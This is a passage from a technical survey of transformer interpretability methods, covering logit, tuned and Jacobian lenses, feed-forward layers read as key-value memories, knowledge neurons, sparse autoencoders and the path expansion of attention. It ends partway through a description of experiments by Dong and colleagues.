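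According to a comment on the post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, the notebook shows that the lens works decently for GPT-2 models of various sizes but is "basically useless" for GPT-Neo, where every layer before the last gives extremely unlikely tokens. The lens worked only somewhat better on the larger GPT-Neo models.

The notebook's changed decoder keeps the model's last block. Instead of decoding x directly, it runs x through that block first:

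logits = U · norm(x + F(x)),

where F(x) is what the last block adds. This helped a good deal with some models. For GPT-Neo it was only a partial fix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues show an example from the 2.7-billion-parameter version in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, where even this decoder gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

### Why a middle layer can be unreadable

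One reader of the original post asked why a coordinate should mean the same thing in different layers. The reply was that the model has residual connections. These carry old contents forward unchanged, but they don't guarantee that a middle layer writes in a form the unembedding can read. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding. The post gives an extreme case, in which every layer rotates the state before doing anything else. A layer can do this despite its residual connection by writing Rx − x, which turns x into Rx. If later layers account for the rotation, the model's predictions stay the same while the lens produces nonsense.

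The lens can mislead even in more ordinary cases. In the two-dimensional example, layer 1 writes (0, 2), which the lens shows as strong support for "stops". Layer 2 then reads the second coordinate and, as a result, writes (1, −1), which moves the prediction to "falls". The (0, 2) could therefore be a signal to layer 2 that happens to point in the direction of "stops", and the lens can't distinguish this from a provisional prediction that layer 2 corrects.

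### The tuned lens

The usual remedy has been to translate each layer's state before decoding it. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues computes

logits = U · norm(Ax + b),

with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer, together called a translator. The vector b makes up for what the later layers add on average, which the plain lens replaces with zero. The matrix A corrects for changes in how the model represents information. Belrose and colleagues found that a few coordinates with very large variance can appear partway through a model, and that the pattern of correlations among the others also drifts from layer to layer.

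Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts the translators to minimize the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the model's final prediction. The target is that prediction instead of the correct next token so that training doesn't reward a translator for learning anything the model hasn't learned. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

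Belrose and colleagues tested the plain lens on several newer models. In the smallest of Meta's OPT models and a small version of the multilingual model BLOOM, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The disappearance of the input in GPT-2 therefore doesn't hold for transformers in general.

They also measured bias by averaging the readings at one layer over a large amount of text and comparing them with the average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large, differ by 0.0068 bits. Since a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction, this bias makes it hard to interpret the readings as beliefs that the model updates from layer to layer.

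The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested. To check that the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model, "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affect the lens, then erased each one and measured the effect on the model's output. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens without affecting the model.

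One application of the readings was detecting prompt injections, which are hostile instructions inserted into a prompt. A detector scores 1 if it separates altered from normal prompts perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the same detection algorithm scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the plain one. However, a simpler method that used only the middle layer's state also scored 1.00, and the tuned lens beat that method on only one of nine tasks. The experiment shows that the tuned lens extracts more than the plain lens, but not that detecting prompt injections requires a lens.

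### Skipping ahead

A translator may predict the model's output well by doing the work of the layers it skips. In the two-dimensional example, layer 2 turns a state (a, b) into (a + b/2, b/2) as long as its hidden unit is active. A translator for layer 1 could learn exactly this map. It would turn (1, 2) into (2, 1), and the lens would give "falls" a probability of 67 per cent before the model had computed that answer. This is a better reading than "stops" if layer 1's output is information for layer 2 to use, but if that output is a provisional prediction, the tuned lens hides it.

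Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this skipping in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared both lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens, which computes

logits = U · norm(Jx).

Here J is a matrix of derivatives that measures how a small change to the state at one token would change the final state at that token and later ones. The derivatives are averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one prompt. J is not trained to match the output. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

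On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The plain lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave word fragments below 58 per cent of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent onwards. Its readings differed from those of the other two lenses in a fairly regular way:

| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
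|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | Noise | No meaningful reading | Noise |
| About 38 to 58% | Mostly noise | Likely output | Intermediate steps |
| About 62 to 92% | Intermediate steps | Likely output | Intermediate steps |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

The Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate steps best on all six sets of test prompts, and the tuned lens did worst overall. These tests put the tuned lens at a disadvantage, since it is trained to match the model's next-token prediction and every prompt had an intermediate step that differed from the output. The tuned lens matched that prediction best of the three at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention on questions with several steps, where erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output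 about twice as much as erasing the direction from either of the other lenses. It isn't clear how far the method generalizes to small models, and one LessWrong post is titled *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*.

### Early guesses or an artefact?

The first third of a model remains the hardest part to read. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models, including Pythia 6.9B. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75 per cent of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80 per cent of these early guesses changed by the end. They concluded that models start from general word frequencies and then use context to refine their guesses. With the plain lens, by contrast, rare tokens dominate the early layers.

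Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the frequent words in such results may come from the translator rather than the state. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A is practically the identity, so the tuned lens differs from the plain lens almost entirely by the constant b, which doesn't depend on the text.

Gupta and colleagues made two checks on their own models. In the first, the tuned lens gave common words the same average probability at early layers as the model did in its final output. A translator that ignored the state and always returned the average prediction would also pass this check. In the second, they retrained the translators with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early guess. This result is harder to explain as an artefact of training, but it concerns only one word.

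Gupta and colleagues have better evidence for the middle layers, because it includes a test that doesn't use a lens. According to the tuned lens, a model answering a multiple-choice question first collects the valid options, such as A to D, among its top guesses and then chooses between them. For the test, they took a state from a sentiment task, where the valid answers were "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the state was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted past a certain depth. In three of the four models, this depth matched the layer at which the lens showed all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B it did not, partly because the lens ranked "neutral", which was not a valid answer, among the top guesses.

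### Which readings to trust

The plain lens seems more reliable when it detects an answer than when it doesn't. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the lens to detect whether a model's state already favours the correct answer at each step of its written reasoning. It compares the results with those from Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into another prompt and has a model put the state's content into words (Goswami and Bompilwar, *Lenses* course notes, 2024). Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed 75.6 per cent of the time at middle layers. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the lens did not.

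Patchscopes is an imperfect standard, though, because it disagreed with the lens about as often at the final layer, where the lens reproduces the model's output. The same paper reports at least 99.2 per cent agreement between the plain and tuned lenses, but the tuned lens's translators were trained on only 30 examples, which may not have moved them far from their starting point.

The better lens also depends on the purpose. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses lens readings to choose the layer at which to add a vector that pushes a model towards a certain answer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the plain lens pointed to the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five kinds of task. The tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies it pointed to a layer three away from the best, where steering had 8 per cent of the best possible effect. Yet the tuned lens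 could read more from some middle layers, scoring 0.698 on geography at layer 22 against 0.260 for the plain lens. The likely reason is that this kind of steering works through the unembedding's coordinates, which the plain lens measures, while the tuned lens's translator can find information that such steering can't use.

Training a translator does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) studies language models that also process images, and compares how often the lenses give an interpretable reading of the vectors that represent parts of an image. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the plain lens in one of four models and lower in the other three. In one of those three, it improved the score at early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31.

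Even an accurate reading doesn't establish that the model uses the information the lens decodes. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, takes a cautious approach, applying the plain lens only to the last ten layers and treating the results as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

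The final prediction isn't always the best standard for judging an earlier reading. When Belrose and colleagues put wrong examples in the prompt, the accuracy of tuned-lens readings in three models peaked at 40 to 45 per cent in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a similar effect with sequences from an artificial random process, whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated. Tuned-lens readings at early to middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output was. The translators were trained only to match that output, so the better prediction must have come from the model. Later layers moved away from it, perhaps because they apply patterns learned from ordinary text that don't fit the artificial process.

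## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The logit lens decodes a token's running total but doesn't show which part of the model changed it. Researchers can trace a feed-forward layer's changes to single hidden units, because the layer's output is a sum with one term per unit. They call this the key-value reading. It is older than the residual-stream view, and the best-known paper on it also describes how predictions build up across layers through the residual connection.

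### One term per hidden unit

Each hidden unit has two vectors of weights, both as long as the residual stream. Its memory key k comes from the layer's first matrix, and its memory value v comes from the second. For a layer with m hidden units, leaving out constants,

FF(x) = ReLU(x · k₁) v₁ + ReLU(x · k₂) v₂ + … + ReLU(x · kₘ) vₘ.

The dot product of the input x and a memory key measures how well they match. The ReLU of this dot product, the memory coefficient, sets how much of the memory value the layer adds to the stream. In the two-dimensional example, layer 1 has the memory key (1, 0) and the memory value (0, 2), and its coefficient for "rain" is 1.

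The formula holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it can't establish that a layer works as a memory. Whether the layer does depends on what the keys match and what the values do. The ReLU ties each key to its own value. Without it, the two matrices would collapse into a single linear layer, and Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) note in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* that there is no unique way to write such a layer as keys and values.

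### Memory networks and attention

The comparison is with memory networks, a design from shortly before the transformer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a model that answers questions about a short story. It stores each sentence as two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for reading out, and turns the question into a vector u. One retrieval step, or hop, computes

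pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ), o = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …,

and then replaces u with u + o. On questions that required two sentences from the story, the error rate was 62.0 per cent with one hop, 15.6 per cent with two and 14.0 per cent with three.

After three hops, the state is u + o₁ + o₂ + o₃, and one matrix followed by a softmax turns it into an answer. Each hop reads the state through dot products, without first applying a nonlinear function to it. The basic memory network of 2015 therefore combined a running total with linear reads, a combination the 2016 ResNet lacked. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, however, used the sum only to stack hops.

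A feed-forward layer differs from a hop in two ways. Its memory keys and values are trained weights that stay the same for every text, whereas a memory network, like an attention head, computes them from the text. The feed-forward layer also uses a ReLU instead of a softmax. Softmax weights add up to one, so raising the weight of one memory lowers the others, and the model always retrieves something. With a ReLU, several keys can contribute strongly at once, as *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) points out. If no key matches, the layer adds only a constant.

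Vaswani and colleagues had noticed the similarity to attention by the third version of their paper, which has an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters". They replaced each feed-forward layer with attention heads whose keys and values were trained weights, keeping the number of parameters the same. With 1,536 key-value pairs in each of 8 heads, the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 25.8 to 25.5. With 512 pairs per head, it rose to 25.9. (The appendix lists 8 heads for this second model in the text and 16 in the table, but only 16 fits the stated number of parameters.) Training took 16 hours instead of 12.

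In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) removed the feed-forward layers. They gave each attention head extra keys and values that were trained weights, and applied a single softmax over these and the tokens of the text. At predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, their model with 114 million parameters matched an earlier transformer with 209 million. Without the extra vectors, it did poorly. Keeping a separate feed-forward layer and replacing its ReLU with a softmax also gave worse results than merging the layer into attention.

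Both groups used the resemblance to redesign the transformer, but neither established what an ordinary feed-forward layer stores. Omer Levy, whom the 2019 paper thanks for comments, was one of the four researchers who took up that question the following year.

### What the memory keys match

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer's blocks, but in 2020 most research on transformers' inner workings concerned attention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied an existing 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model predicts whole words from a vocabulary of about 268,000. Its residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, and each feed-forward layer has 4,096 hidden units, for a total of 65,536 memory keys across the 16 layers.

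Geva et al. picked 10 memory keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix, or beginning, of every training sentence. "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A graduate student in natural language processing then read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each key, described every pattern that at least three prefixes shared, and labelled it shallow (such as a repeated phrase) or semantic (such as a common topic).

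The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 patterns per key. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. In the lower layers, the prefixes often ended in the same word.

| Layer | Pattern | One of the top prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
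| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 13 | Ends partway through a time range | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television shows | "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's" |

As a check, Geva and colleagues removed one word from each of the top 50 prefixes for each of 1,600 keys. The end of the prefix mattered more than the beginning, but removing the last word had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This is consistent with upper layers responding more to topics than to particular words.

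The annotators saw only the top 25 prefixes for each memory, though, and these may not be representative of the rest. Geva and colleagues also report that a typical input activates 10 to 50 per cent of the memories in a layer, so an average memory must be active on at least a tenth of inputs, or about ten million prefixes in the training text.

The top prefixes also show which texts a key responds to now, which may differ from the texts that shaped it in training. Irie and colleagues describe an exact link to the training data, based on a result from the 1960s. Gradient descent changes a linear layer's matrix by adding, at each step t, the product of an error signal eₜ and the training input xₜ. For a new input x, the trained layer's output is therefore

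W₀x + (x₁ · x) e₁ + (x₂ · x) e₂ + …,

where W₀ is the matrix before training. Here the keys are the training inputs themselves. The list gets very long, with 384,000 entries for a small classifier of handwritten digits, so Irie and colleagues worked with small models. In a recurrent language model, a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal" best matched three training passages, all about warships, that continued "Her" with "main", "secondary" and "primary".

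### What the memory values predict

Geva and colleagues read a memory value by multiplying it by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with a whole state. This gives a score for every word. The value's coefficient is positive and scales all the scores equally, so it doesn't change their order.

If a feed-forward layer predicts by looking things up, each memory value should give high probability to words that tend to follow the pattern its key matches. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top word was the next word after the prefix that most strongly activated its key. The rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11 on to a peak of 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random word.

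That baseline is easy to beat, because most words in such a large vocabulary are rare, and always guessing "the" would easily beat it too. Pairing each key with another unit's value would be a stricter baseline. Some individual memories were much more convincing. One value in layer 15 favoured "part", which followed 92 per cent of its key's top 50 prefixes. Of the 100 values that gave their top word the highest probability, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 had a top word that followed at least one of their key's top 50 prefixes.

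Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may represent words in a different space from the upper layers, so the unembedding would be unable to decode the lower layers' representations. This mismatch is also one of the main limitations of the logit lens.

### From memories to a prediction

The last part of the 2020 analysis covers how thousands of memories produce one prediction. In tests on 4,000 prefixes from text held out of training, hundreds of memories were active in each layer. In every layer, for at least 68 per cent of the prefixes, the top word of the layer's whole output was not the top word of any memory value.

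A sum can favour a word that none of its parts favours. Suppose a layer in the two-dimensional example retrieves the memory value (0, 1) with a coefficient of 3 and (1, −1) with a coefficient of 2:

| Part of the output | "rain" | "falls" | "stops" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (0, 1) | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 × (1, −1) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

One memory ranks "stops" first and the other ranks "rain" first, but the layer's top prediction is "falls", which both memories rank second. In the minority of real cases where the layer's top prediction matched that of one of its memories, 60 per cent of the predictions were common words such as "the" or "of", and 43 per cent of the prefixes had fewer than five tokens. Perhaps single memories handle very common patterns, while other patterns need a combination of memories.

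Geva and colleagues then applied the same analysis across layers. Let r be the state entering a feed-forward layer, including whatever attention has added. The layer computes its output y from a normalized copy of r, and the residual connection produces r + y. They decoded r, y and r + y with the unembedding and compared the top words.

In the bottom few layers, the top word of r already matched the model's final prediction for roughly a third of the prefixes. This share grew rapidly from layer 10 onwards, and the probability of the final prediction followed a similar trend. Within a layer, the top word of r usually stayed the same after y was added, even though the top word of y was usually different. When it did change, it usually became a third word, a compromise like "falls" in the table, and seldom the top word of y. In 100 such cases from the last layer, 66 changed to an unrelated word,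 such as from "people" to "same", and 34 to a related one, such as from "gastric" to "stomach". Geva and colleagues concluded that the model builds its prediction gradually, and conjectured that a feed-forward layer may sometimes "veto" the current top word, letting another replace it.

This comes close to the residual-stream view, because one matrix puts the running total, a layer's output and a single unit's output on the same scale. The 2020 paper doesn't compute virtual weights, though, so it doesn't explain how layers read from one another. It also includes the attention layers' contributions in r without separating them. Elhage and colleagues made most of their progress on attention and little on feed-forward layers, so the two papers cover largely complementary parts of the transformer.

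The first version of the paper appeared in December 2020, a year before the 2021 framework paper. The account of refinement is in a revised version that cites a preprint from May 2021, so parts of that account may have been written a few months after the first version. The revised version cites neither the logit lens post nor the earlier studies of refinement in residual networks, so Geva and colleagues may have reached these ideas independently.

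### Knowledge neurons

If these memories store facts, it should be possible to find and change the ones that hold a particular fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this with BERT-base, which has 36,864 hidden units in its feed-forward layers. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" for 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings for each type of fact.

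To score a hidden unit, Dai and colleagues raised its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and added up the gradients of the correct answer's probability. The score approximates how much that probability would drop if that unit alone were set to zero. They kept units that scored at least a fifth as high as the best unit and that recurred across most wordings of the same fact. They called these units knowledge neurons and found an average of 4.13 per fact. This average is weak evidence of how widely BERT spreads a fact, because they adjusted the threshold for recurrence until the average was between two and five.

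| Test | Knowledge neurons | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the correct answer's probability when set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% (units chosen by activation) |
| Change when doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% (units chosen by activation) |
| Model gives the new answer after an edit | 34.4% | 0% (random units) |

The selection method nearly guarantees the first result, because its score already measures the effect of setting a unit to zero. Setting the units to zero also leaves about 70 per cent of the probability in place, so BERT must use other components too. A test on sentences from the web is more informative. The units averaged an activation of 0.485 on texts that named both parts of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that named only the first part. For Ireland's capital, the sentences that activated the units most said that Dublin is the capital, while those that activated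 them least mentioned both places without saying so.

The edit in the last row changes what a unit writes to the stream. Dai and colleagues replaced its memory value v with

v − t + 8t′,

where t and t′ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the 20 most frequently shared memory values to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled the perplexity on prompts about that relation and raised it by 1.1 per cent on other relations. For places of work, the side effect was larger, at 10.1 per cent.

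Facts of the same type shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different types shared 0.09. Some of these neurons may therefore respond to a relation such as "capital of" rather than to one particular fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes a method for finding such neurons in models that process images. The name "knowledge neuron" implies more than these experiments establish, and the title of *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) raises the same doubt.

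### Updates that promote concepts

Predicting one particular next word is a demanding test for a memory value. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues instead asked whether the words a value favours have anything in common. The paper cites the 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues, which had appeared three months earlier, for the idea of the state as an information stream.

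They sampled 10 memory values per layer from the same 16-layer model and from a 12-layer GPT-2. Annotators looked for concepts that covered at least 4 of a value's top 30 tokens. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". The table gives the share of top tokens that belonged to a concept.

| What the annotators read | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
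|---|---|---|
| Single memory values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs, not counting concepts made up of stop words or punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The gap between real memory values and random vectors is wider than it looks. In the 16-layer model, every concept found in the random vectors was a group of names. In GPT-2, semantic concepts covered 24.9 per cent of the top tokens for real memory values and 4 per cent for random vectors.

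Lower layers also had readable values, which partly answers the objection from 2020. A value can favour a set of related words without predicting the next word. A layer's whole output was much harder to read, so interpreting single memories doesn't necessarily explain what the layer does.

Geva and colleagues also revisited the idea of a veto in their 2022 paper. For 2,000 examples, they examined the 10 memories that contributed most to each layer's output in a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. When a layer made a word the lasting top prediction, these memories added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the largest contribution averaged 8.5. When a layer displaced the top word, they added 0.1 to that word's logit on average, so other words seemed to overtake it. In the 16-layer model, the averages were near zero in both cases, and only the largest contributions differed, at 1.2 and 0.5. Geva and colleagues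 concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words. In the last few layers, however, some memories pushed the top word down strongly.

The distinction between promotion and elimination is less clear than this suggests, because promoting one word enough has the same effect as pushing down the others. A word's probability can fall even when its logit rises. In the two-dimensional example, layer 1 adds 2 to the logit of "falls" but 4 to that of "stops", and the probability of "falls" drops from 42 to 27 per cent.

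An intervention gives better evidence that the readings are meaningful. Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes choosing 10 memory values in GPT-2 that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while a filter that banned certain words reduced it to 46.9 per cent. The intervention also worsened perplexity, from 21.7 to 25.3. When they chose 10 values with an automatic toxicity rating instead, the share of toxic continuations fell only to 52.7 per cent.

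### Units with several meanings

Perhaps the most serious objection to interpreting single units is polysemanticity, the tendency of one unit to respond to several unrelated things. The 2020 data already suggest it, with an average of 3.6 patterns per key. One memory key in layer 5 responded to prefixes that ended in "press", meaning either pressing a button or the news media, but two of its top 25 prefixes ended in "switched".

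A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's output from a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at once. It has the same form as a feed-forward layer, with a coefficient and an output vector for each unit, but researchers train it in the hope that each unit, or feature, will have one meaning. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the extra network is worth the trouble. These are their results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

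| Measure | All memories | Top 10 memories per token | Sparse autoencoder | Memories with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output's variance explained | 100% | 16% | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy of classifiers that use a few features | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| How well a written summary predicts a feature's activity | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Splitting of one concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
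| Separation of concepts that often occur together | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders offer only a limited advantage. The autoencoder did better on three of the four measures of interpretability, but the first two gaps are small compared with the spread of the results, and Ye and colleagues found the last measure unstable. The memories split concepts less, and because they are part of the model, they leave nothing out. Keeping only the 10 most active memories nearly closes the gap in the summary test, but those 10 account for just 16 per cent of the output's variance.

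In the column for random weights, an untrained network scores within about 0.03 of the trained memories on the classifier and summary tests, so much of the memories' apparent interpretability doesn't come from training. This result is a problem for both methods. The difference was somewhat larger in Llama 3.1 8B, where trained memories scored 0.751 on the summary test and random ones scored 0.656.

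One of the researchers also rated 50 memories and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the memories and 35 of the autoencoder features. In 2020, annotators found a pattern for every key, but the models were different and the standard was lower, since three similar prefixes out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern. The memories can be "nearly as interpretable" as the autoencoder's features even if most of both are unreadable.

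Many current models have also changed the layer. In a gated feed-forward layer, the coefficient is the product of two readings,

(x · gᵢ) × Swish(x · kᵢ),

where Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU and gᵢ is a second vector of input weights. The output is still a sum over hidden units, but each unit now has two keys. Its coefficient can also be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the memory value and promotes the words at the bottom of its list.

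Methods with similar scores can still find different features. Ye and colleagues compared Gemma's 9,216 memory values with the 16,384 output vectors of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Only 527 memory values had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.9), and 3,780 had none above 0.3. Of the transcoder's vectors, 66 per cent had no counterpart above 0.3 among the memory values. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated meanings that the memories mix together or had produced features that the model doesn't use.

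## Expanding a transformer into paths

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over hidden units, but a nonlinear function sets each unit's coefficient, so one can't carry the sum through the next layer. Attention is easier to expand because, with its pattern held fixed, an attention head only averages vectors and multiplies them by matrices. A stack of attention layers therefore expands into a sum with one term per path, as a linear residual network does.

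Two groups published this expansion in 2021. In March, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas used it in *Attention is not all you need* to prove that attention by itself makes the tokens in a text more and more alike. In December, Elhage and colleagues used it to interpret the weights of small language models.

### One term per path

Let X be a matrix with one row per token, P a head's attention pattern, and M the product of the head's value and output matrices. The head's output is

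P X M.

P combines rows, and M changes each row separately. (With vectors as rows, weight matrices multiply from the right, so a product of them reads from the earliest layer to the latest.) Now take two attention layers without residual connections, so that each replaces its input with the sum of its heads' outputs. Multiplying out gives

X₂ is the sum of P₂P₁XM₁M₂ over every pair of heads, with head 1 in the first layer and head 2 in the second.

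With L layers of H heads there are Hᴸ terms, each with the same form as a single head. In each term, the product of the attention patterns is another matrix of averaging weights, which depends on the text, while the product of the weight matrices depends only on training. Dong and colleagues also show that the biases together add the same constant vector to every token.

A residual connection gives each path one more option at every layer. Dong and colleagues write this option as head 0, with the identity matrix as both its pattern and its weights. There are then (H + 1)ᴸ paths. A network with six layers of two heads has 64 paths without residual connections, all of length six. With them it has 729:

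| Heads on the path | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 1 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 |

The count differs from that of an image ResNet only because a path that enters a layer must also choose a head.

### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

To measure how much the tokens differ, Dong and colleagues subtract one vector from every row of X, choosing the vector that leaves the smallest remainder. Let r be the size of that remainder. If r is zero, all tokens have the same vector and X has a rank of at most one. For an attention layer without a residual connection, they prove that

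new r ≤ c × r³, with c = 4βH/√d,

where d is the dimension of the queries and keys and β is an upper limit on the size of each head's weights.

The cube comes from two effects. First, the tokens' attention weights differ by only about r². The softmax is unaffected by any amount added equally to all of a token's scores, so only products of two remainders can make the tokens attend differently. Second, the vectors being averaged differ by only about r. When r is small, the tokens' averages therefore differ by about r² × r.

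Applying the inequality L times gives an exponent of 3ᴸ, so the collapse is doubly exponential. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, r is at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and about 0.000000007 after three. Repeated averaging with fixed weights would typically shrink the differences between tokens by a roughly constant factor each time. Attention shrinks them faster because tokens that are more alike also have more similar attention weights.

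The theorem guarantees this only if r starts below 1/√c. If c is 1 and r is 2, the upper limit after one layer is 8, which is higher than where r started. But Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside the guaranteed range. Their proof also requires every token to attend to every other, as in BERT. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extended the result to GPT-style models, though with an ordinary exponential rate. The newer proof needs only one token that can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens, as the first token can in a GPT-style model. The newer bound also shrinks more slowly when each token attends only to its neighbours, or when attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

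### What prevents the collapse

Real transformers don't collapse like this, and Dong and colleagues looked for the reason in the parts their theorem leaves out. They ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. Without residual connections, the tokens in all three models quickly became almost identical, whether or not the models had been trained. Keeping the feed-forward layers made no visible difference. Dong and colleagues warn that the experiment may understate the role of these layers, because removing the residual connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward layers inputs unlike those in training.

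A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to move two points a single step along two circular arcs, then repeatedly fed its output back in. With attention alone, the two points drifted together. Training difficulties can't explain this, because the layer had learned the single step almost perfectly. A residual connection or a feed-forward layer stopped or drastically slowed the drift, but so did a wider model. At a width of 128, the drift was hardly visible even with attention alone. This is in line with the theorem, where larger weights weaken the bound.

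The theory of residual connections is less complete than the experiments. Dong and colleagues prove that r never shrinks for some weights, but their example sets all the value matrices to zero, so the layers do nothing. Their upper bound for networks with residual connections is too large to be informative, and they leave a tight lower bound as an open problem. For feed-forward layers, they multiply c by a number that measures how much the layer can amplify differences, so a layer that amplifies them more can slow the collapse.

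They also concluded that layer normalization plays no role, because it amounts to multiplying by another matrix, which can't raise the rank. But a matrix whose rows are nearly identical can still have full rank, so an argument about exact rank doesn't show how fast the rows converge. Wu and colleagues refuted the conclusion by studying RMSNorm in networks without residual connections or feed-forward layers. The tokens still collapse if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, but with other value matrices the network can settle into states of any rank from one to full.

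### Testing short and long paths

To find out which paths contribute most to a trained model's predictions, Dong and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on three tasks: memorizing random binary labels for every token of 500 sentences, sorting eight letters alphabetically, and deciding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the group. After training, they sampled paths of a given length, added up their outputs, and made predictions from that sum alone.

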